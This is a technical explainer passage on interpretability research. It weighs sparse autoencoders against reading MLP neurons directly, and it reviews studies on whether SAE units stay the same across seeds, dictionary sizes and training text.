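Steering with one unit wouldn't reveal the mistake. Adding the giraffe unit's direction moves all fifty numbers towards a giraffe's values, so the model draws a giraffe, as you'd expect from the unit's label. Mixing two units would be more informative. Suppose a giraffe has height 5 and furriness 1, and a bear has height 2 and furriness 5. Adding half of each direction gives height 3.5 and furriness 3, and the model draws a single, moderately furry animal of intermediate height. Someone who knew about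 the variables could explain that result more easily than someone who had only the list of animals.

Bricken and colleagues' experiment with a shuffled transformer also doesn't settle whether the units belong to the model. It showed that good units depend on something the model learned. The giraffe unit does too, because training created the fifty numbers whose values cluster by animal, but it still isn't one of the variables the model uses.

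Unlike the animal model, a language model performs a huge number of tasks, but only a few on any given token. For example, the height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb rarely matter at the same time. Variables that all vary together within one task can therefore be zero on nearly all text, which makes them sparse enough for an SAE to find.

The size of the dictionary also affects whether an SAE's units match the model's own variables. Suppose a model has 1,000 tasks, each with 50 variables and 1,000 common combinations of their values. One unit per variable takes 50,000 units, which would fit in an SAE with 65,536, but one unit per combination takes a million. The limited space therefore favours the variables, even though the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. If this is right, a larger dictionary could reconstruct activations better but match the model's variables less closely,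 so training larger SAEs might not produce a more complete list of features.

A model might also use both levels, with one later circuit responding to the elephant direction as a whole and others reading size and furriness. There would then be good reason to count elephant, size and furriness as features. But the fifty variables already add up to the whole activation, so if the elephant unit were also active at full strength, the reconstruction would be twice as long as the activation. An SAE has to divide each activation into contributions that add up to it, whereas the model's features only have to be readable from the activation and need not add up to it.

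### Assumptions built into the encoder

An SAE imposes more than sparsity on the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every encoder assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in activation space, and that the SAE finds the concepts that fit. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK unit fires where its reading is among the k largest, which gives it a wedge-shaped region suited to concepts that lie at different angles from one another.

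Suppose three concepts, such as a small, medium and large amount of something, lie at points 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU unit's activation cannot rise and then fall along that line, so any unit that fires at 2 also fires at 1 or 3, and no unit can represent the medium amount alone.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to avoid this. Each unit has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its reading depends on the squared distance from the activation to that point. The sparsemax function then turns the readings into nonnegative numbers that add up to 1 and are often exactly zero. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and an activation at 2, the squared distances are 1, 0 and 1. If the sharpness setting λ is 1, the code is (0, 1, 0), so only the middle unit fires.

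In artificial data with clusters in a plane, a flat boundary couldn't isolate one of the clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had no unit that matched that cluster, and TopK struggled with it too. SpaDE had good units for both this cluster and an easier one. In data where some concepts took up more dimensions than others, TopK also poorly reconstructed concepts with more dimensions than the k units it allowed. Hindupur and colleagues found similar limitations in a small transformer trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2.

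How much this matters for language models depends on how their concepts are arranged. *the world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects evidence that many concepts lie on loops and curves. For example, the days of the week and the months of the year form loops, and the years of history form a smooth curve. An SAE can cover a curve with many units, one for each short stretch, as in the earlier example of digits on a circle. The number of stretches and where they begin and end then depend partly on the SAE.

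This argument gives stronger support to the claim that SAEs miss features than to the claim that they invent them. If a concept has its own direction, an encoder that assumes separate directions may describe it correctly. The experiments on real networks also used models very different from a large language model. But if a different encoder would have produced a different list of concepts, no single list can be treated as the model's own. This includes SpaDE's list, since SpaDE also makes assumptions, and Hindupur and colleagues doubt that any one design is best for all data.

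### What a neuron writes

The other argument starts from the way an MLP neuron affects the residual stream. The block's second matrix has one column for each neuron. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, a neuron adds this one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. If the neurons have activations h₁, h₂, … and vectors w₁, w₂, …, the block's output has almost the same form as an SAE's reconstruction:

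```
MLP block:  m  = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ... + hₙwₙ
SAE:        x̂  = b₀ + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + ... + fₙuₙ
```

The model itself computes the neurons' sum, which is exact, whereas the SAE's sum is approximate and depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and the random initialization. Someone who wants a dictionary of directions could therefore start with the one already in the model's weights. But that dictionary covers only what the MLP blocks write to the stream, which also contains the token's embedding and the outputs of the attention blocks.

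In many current models, a neuron computes two values from the stream, a gate and a second value. It passes the gate through SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second value. If the gate is 3 and the second value is −2, SiLU turns 3 into 2.86 and the activation is −5.7. The neuron then adds its vector times −5.7 to the stream, which moves the stream in the direction opposite to the vector. Because positive and negative activations can have different meanings, researchers often study them separately and call each one a neuron pole.

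Neurons may have looked worse than they are because of how researchers compared them with SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier studies of circuits used the coordinates of the MLP block's output as the neuron baseline. Those are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The neurons come one step earlier, before the MLP's second matrix.

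Arora and colleagues tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the others at their average values. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, which matched the results for SAE units. The sentences followed four simple templates, so the result may not carry over to less regular behaviour.

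They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and from these they selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Changing the activations in five of the groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing those in the states group did not. This resembles Templeton and colleagues' result for Kobe Bryant and Sacramento, but Arora and colleagues did not use an SAE. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

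### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped persuade the field that neurons were tangled. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread their evidence.

Cammarata first re-examines the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Zoom In* had found no subtle feature common to the two. Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article that draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

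Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He has never seen this kind of recovery in any other circuit and knows of no published example.

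InceptionV1's last layer had been the worst case, and people could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. When he trained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition explained the mixtures, a smaller network should force more unrelated things into each neuron. He found instead that smaller networks had coarser categories. One neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This is his best evidence against superposition in neurons, though an image classifier has far fewer concepts to represent than a language model.

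For language models, Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something nearby, and then from there to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

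Superposition allows unrelated features to share a neuron as long as they rarely occur together. If recursive generalization is the explanation instead, each new meaning should be close to an old one, and researchers should be able to watch it develop during training. But even if Cammarata is right about how the "iy" neuron developed, the neuron still responds to several things, and anyone who uses it has to know all of them.

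In 2023, Bricken and colleagues' rater couldn't interpret the median neuron, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. By contrast, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the poles do one main thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

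Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one thing and which activations one ignores as too weak. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He subtitles the essay a working hypothesis, and includes the figures partly because early readers felt lost without a rough number. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than the retrained image models, where he changed the architecture and saw the neurons change.

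### Tests on a language model

Goodfire followed the essay in November 2026 with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller blocks called experts and a router activates a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter on each pass through the model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3%.

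To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They grouped its firings by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for "Tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

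AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and used these predictions in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. This applied to strong activations.
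- Agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, because a description such as "text about Colorado" would pick out the right passages without showing which words matter. The second is much harder with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as baselines, which are needed because an agent good enough at finding patterns might produce a plausible description of almost any direction.

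Supporters of SAEs rely on much the same kinds of test, checking whether descriptions predict firing and whether interventions have the expected effects. If such tests can't prove that an SAE unit is a feature, they can't prove that a neuron is one either. A neuron has the advantage of being part of the model, so researchers can ask what it does without first asking whether it exists. But Tigges and colleagues often describe a neuron by its modes, which they find by clustering, and this brings back some of the analysis that reading neurons directly was supposed to avoid.

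### Reading neurons by their output

Two posts by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, written as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, focus on what a neuron contributes to the model's output rather than on what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

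Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, because unrelated inputs can require the same output.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is compatible with Lawson and colleagues' finding of less stability in their shared SAE, whose units could switch off while their directions were still present in the residual stream.

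Facts remained spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could interpret them individually.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons are especially convenient for studying fine-tuning, because researchers can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to look for behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced, such as backdoors. Researchers using SAEs would first have to check that the dictionary still suited the fine-tuned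 model.

### Replies

Cammarata's essay drew a lot of attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. It also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

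Hilton's objection is about understanding whole models, and Cammarata could be right about most neurons without understanding a whole model. Other critics have examined Goodfire's measurements more directly. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons one must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

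In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed on each token went up:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
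| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the same model use between 10 and 150 units per layer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an SAE's error can raise the loss by more than 2.9%, but it shows why many researchers still want something sparser than neurons. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons, as with the 200 for verb agreement.

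inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept leaves out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. Counting it raises the figure to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or to 12% if one ranks all the active neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used. None of these results tests Cammarata's 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons mean and not how many are needed.

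Results may also depend on the text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, glitch tokens (which cause strange behaviour), system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A simple standard would be whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is a reasonable demand because people most need interpretability when a model does something unexpected. It also applies to SAEs, since their units depend on the text used to train them.

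Readable neurons don't show what the residual stream contains, and this is the most important reply for SAEs trained on the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream of a typical well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity, but not in its neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the stream.

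The numbers support her second point. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and its stream has 5,376 dimensions, or roughly one for every 250 neurons. If every neuron had a distinct meaning, the stream would have to hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. But many neurons may write similar vectors, so the number of distinct concepts could be much smaller.

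Later layers also receive only the sum of these vectors. Suppose 286,000 neurons each wrote a random direction with strength 1. By the interference formula used earlier, the typical error in reading any one of them would be √(286,000/5,376), or about 7 times the signal. Real neurons must therefore differ greatly in strength, write related directions, or work in groups that later layers read together. If they work in groups, a group's combined direction could be a feature of the stream even though no single neuron writes it, and an SAE might find that direction when a list of neurons would not show it.

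## Whether different autoencoders find the same units

If the residual stream contains a direction that an SAE can find, a second SAE trained on the same stream should find it too. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the autoencoder but not the language model. A unit that appears with one seed but not another is therefore a problem for the view that SAE units are the model's features, and is what one would expect if the units came from the autoencoder instead.

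A real feature might fail this test because the dictionary has room for only some features, and runs differ in which ones take the last places. A unit might also appear in every run without being a feature. For example, every SAE trained on the animal-drawing model in the previous section would probably have a giraffe unit, because the sparsity penalty favours one regardless of the seed.

### What counts as the same unit

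Two SAEs list their units in unrelated orders, so unit 12 in one may correspond to unit 9,000 in the other. To pair them up, researchers need a measure of similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues define three, each of which equals 1 for a perfect match:

| Measure | What it compares | Calculation for units j and k |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The directions the units write | uⱼ · uₖ, with both directions of length 1 |
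| Co-activation | The tokens on which the units fire, and how strongly | mean(fⱼfₖ) / √(mean(fⱼ²) · mean(fₖ²)) |
| Effect on output | The changes in the model's output when each unit's contribution is removed | The same ratio, with the changes in output in place of fⱼ and fₖ |

Decoder cosine and co-activation can give opposite results. Suppose the direction g represents an opening bracket, and four tokens contain g with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first two in code and the last two in ordinary prose. One unit fires on brackets in code, with values 1, 2, 0 and 0. Another fires on brackets in prose, with values 0, 0, 3 and 4. Both units write g, so their decoder cosine is 1, and together they reconstruct the bracket perfectly. But they never fire on the same token, so their co-activation is 0.

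Two units that always fire together can write perpendicular directions. Even units that write nearly identical directions can have different effects on later layers. Suppose one unit writes u + 0.1v and another writes u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. The two directions have a cosine of 0.98, but if later layers respond only to v, removing one unit has the opposite effect to removing the other.

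Most studies compare units by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, because this requires only the SAEs' weights. Some pair each unit with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, while others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers usually count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Random directions in a residual stream are nearly perpendicular, so a match at this level is not due to chance. The threshold is still loose, because at a cosine of 0.7 only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

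### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026) published the best-known test, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair units from different SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

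Two SAEs with 32,768 units on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their units. SAEs with 131,072 units on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The pairs of units matched across SAEs fell into two fairly distinct groups. Close pairs tended to fire in similar contexts and have similar labels, while distant pairs were usually unrelated.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the units in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That is more than we would expect if each run sampled from a modest list of features, because nine runs together should have covered most of the list. The share of unmatched units fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

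Some of the unmatched units were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The unit paired with it in the second SAE fired on fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. Units that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but units with good labels did not always appear in other runs.

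The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as k, the number of active units, increased, and it rose with longer training. It was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia, SAEs trained on MLP outputs had more overlap than SAEs trained on the residual stream. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

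The two headline figures come from MLP outputs. The largest study of the residual stream is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each unit in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a unit whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, about 75% did. Roughly half of the units had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth had one in 5% or fewer.

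The unstable units, which rarely reappeared, also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable units for every stable one, but removing the stable units still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Labels for unstable units mentioned a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable units, whose labels more often described phrases or groups of related meanings.

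A unit that appears in one autoencoder but not another may still capture real structure in the activations. Suppose part of the activation can point anywhere in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active units. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a dictionary that works equally well, but each new direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the first set, a cosine of only 0.5, so the two dictionaries have no matching units.

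Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in training. They made artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable units from different seeds also covered much the same part of the stream. However, that part was equivalent to about 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the overlap is weaker evidence than a shared plane would be.

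As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stable units disappeared, although many units still received labels that scored well. Agreement between runs therefore depends on something the model has learned, and measuring that agreement can reveal a failure that labels alone would not.

### Changing the size

Dictionary size also poses a problem, because several narrower units in a large dictionary can replace one unit in a small one. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a unit for base64 text split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only difference, a larger dictionary would describe the same things in finer detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where a "canonical"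 set of units is one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

Their first method, SAE stitching, moves units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They applied it to SAEs with 768 to 98,304 units on the residual stream of GPT-2, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs. It works as follows:

1. For each unit in the larger SAE, find the highest decoder cosine with any unit in the smaller one.
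2. If this is below a threshold, 0.7 for GPT-2, classify the unit as novel. Otherwise, classify it as a reconstruction unit.
3. Add the novel units to the smaller SAE. Its error usually falls, because they supply information it lacked.
4. Adding a reconstruction unit usually raises the error, because the SAE then counts the same information twice. So link every reconstruction unit to all the similar units in the smaller SAE, and swap each linked group as a whole.

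Leask and colleagues repeated these steps to expand a dictionary from 768 units to 1,536, and then in stages to 12,288. The error fell on average at each stage. Of the 1,536 units, 657 were novel. One novel unit fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was noticeably higher on text where this unit fired. A small dictionary therefore misses some information altogether, as one would expect if there is more to represent than it has units for.

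The reconstruction units were harder to reconcile with that account. Some resembled several units in the smaller SAE at once, so they seemed to be combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six units, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine units, one for each combination, and use only one. This is sparser and lowers the L1 penalty, as with the giraffe unit, but the larger SAE no longer has a separate unit for blue.

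To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It learned to reconstruct each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the units of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE.

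This shows that the directions in a large dictionary overlap systematically. It is weaker evidence that the Einstein unit is only a combination of parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and several of the parts would also fit Max Planck, so some of what identifies Einstein may be in the unexplained variance. A model could also have a separate feature for Einstein that happens to point partly towards "scientist". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

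### A theory in which larger dictionaries converge

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, accepts that dictionaries vary and argues that the variation follows a pattern. The theory assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M, called atoms, and that the atoms occur in all combinations and with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K units at once. Peng and colleagues prove that an exact dictionary with fewer than M units must sometimes use at least 2K.

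Whether a single "blue square" unit is best depends on the assumption about strengths. If blue and square always have strength 1, one combined direction represents them exactly. But if an activation can contain 0.3 of blue and 0.9 of square, the combined direction has the wrong proportions, and the SAE needs either two units or many versions of the combination. Leask and colleagues' example and the atomic theory therefore make opposite assumptions about the data, and it is an empirical question which is closer to a real residual stream.

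Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, concerns this case. If pᵢ is the fraction of inputs that contain atom i, a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers the atom whenever

```
pᵢ  ≥  C · (sum of the p's of all atoms ranked below the m most common)
```

for some constant C. As m grows, the sum on the right shrinks, so the dictionary recovers a longer stretch from the top of the list of atoms ranked by how common they are. The guarantee is modest. If the p's fall with the square of rank, the right-hand side is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of atoms guaranteed grows only as √m. A dictionary four times as large is then certain to recover twice as many atoms, and the guaranteed share of its units halves. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than this. The principle also requires the SAE to allow the right number of active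 units.

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many units in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different text should share the units for atoms common in both.
- A sufficiently large SAE should have units for both a general category and its members, even if a medium-sized one has lost the general unit.

The tests used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mostly for search and comparison.

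About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 units had matches in all five larger sizes. For SAEs with 16,384 units trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. With PCA, the figure was usually 0% and never above 15%, so similarity between the collections doesn't explain the agreement. Tests of the third prediction used hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 units recovered every level of these hierarchies best.

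In one case, a general unit's coverage of a group of words fell and then recovered as the dictionary grew. With 512 units, a unit for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 units, the dictionary had a separate "ab" unit, and the general unit fired on only 24% of the "ab" words. With 131,072 units, the general unit fired on 95% of them, and the "ab" unit was still present.

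Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. An SAE with room for one unit learns a mixture that fires on all pets. An SAE with room for two learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no unit fires on pets in general. An SAE with room for three can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active units as the largest ones. So splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active units rather than from dictionary size. If so, the combinations that Leask and colleagues found could result from a badly chosen limit. But this explanation fits poorly with the seed experiments. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable units from 5% to 12%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher k. Either those SAEs already allowed too many active units, or the explanation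 does not apply to them.

The main reason for caution is that Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, and they name residual streams as the next thing to test. An embedding is a finished summary, whereas later layers continue to compute with the residual stream. Agreement between their two models was also limited. Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 units in one large dictionary closely matched a unit in the other model's dictionary, based on when the units fired.

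### Making agreement a goal

Researchers could also treat instability as a fault to fix. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that papers should routinely report agreement between runs. If units change with the seed, researchers have to relabel them after each run and cannot check a circuit made of units that exist in only one dictionary.

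The measure of agreement is the average cosine between the directions of paired units, ignoring sign, under the best one-to-one pairing. For TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, the best result from a search over settings was 0.80, so a typical SAE may do worse. Agreement rose steadily with how often a unit fired, from an average of 0.51 for the rarest units to 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with similar directions also had similar labels. A language model rated label similarity at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

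Disagreement between SAEs can be hard to interpret because, in experiments on artificial data, two runs differed even when each dictionary contained nearly all the true features. When an SAE had twice as many units as there were true features, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match in the dictionary was 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because the spare units differed from run to run. When the SAE had a tenth as many units as there were true features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.

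Song and colleagues argue that a decomposition is more useful if it is stable, in reply to the objection that a useful one doesn't have to be unique. A more serious problem is that a method can give consistent results that are wrong. PCA gives the same directions every time on the same data, but few people would call them all features. Gerasimov and colleagues' plain ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable units on GPT-2, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active units.

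Two SAEs can also agree because they started with the same weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one design, the archetypal SAE, to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the original Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers had matched units between layers so successfully.

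Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, but two other seed studies, by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite. Song and colleagues compared the designs at their most consistent settings, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared them at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs also had many units that almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency.

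### Weighting the units

An average over units gives a unit that rarely fires the same weight as one that fires constantly. One-to-one pairing also counts a split as a failure, because only one of the narrower units can be paired with the broad one. Suvorikova and colleagues address both problems using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

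The method gives each unit a mass equal to its average squared value, then moves the first SAE's mass onto the second SAE's units until each of them has its own required mass. There is no penalty for moving mass between units with identical activity, and the penalty is highest between units that never fire together. If one broad unit in the first SAE corresponds to two equally active narrow units in the second, half of its mass goes to each. In one small model, 99% of the mass from a unit for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a single unit in another SAE. This made up only 55% of the second unit's mass, so the second unit covered more than the first.

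Suvorikova and colleagues applied this to TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on four small language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, and two models trained on children's stories. In the three larger models, they ranked the units by the size of their piles. The weakest units, which together held 10% of the sand, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total cost. The strongest units, which together held half the sand, accounted for 16% to 29%.

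How much SAEs disagree can also depend on the text used to compare them. In the smallest model, the same SAEs disagreed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals. In the other three models, an analysis with ten seeds showed no clear difference.

### Where the conflict comes from

The published figures range from 26% to 80%, but they measure different things:

| Study | Activations | Difference between the SAEs | Measure | Result |
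|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | MLP outputs, Pythia-160M and Llama 3 8B | Seed | Same partner twice, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% and 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Residual stream, GPT-2 | Seed | Nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Song and colleagues | Residual stream, Pythia-160M | Seed | Average decoder cosine of pairs | 0.80 |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Training text | One-to-one decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 26% to 59% |

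Peng and colleagues' range includes both of Paulo and Belrose's figures. Peng and colleagues present such numbers as evidence for shared atoms, while Paulo and Belrose present them as evidence against a universal list, so they disagree partly about how much overlap to expect. Peng and colleagues trained their SAEs on different text, which makes matches less likely, but they matched units without using the encoder weights, so their criterion was easier to meet.

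The matching rule accounts for much of the spread. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B with 50 million and 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 83% of units, but only 29% also had both cos
ine similarities above 0.7. With 5 million tokens instead of 50 million, the figures fell to 67% and 2%, even though the SAE already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million.

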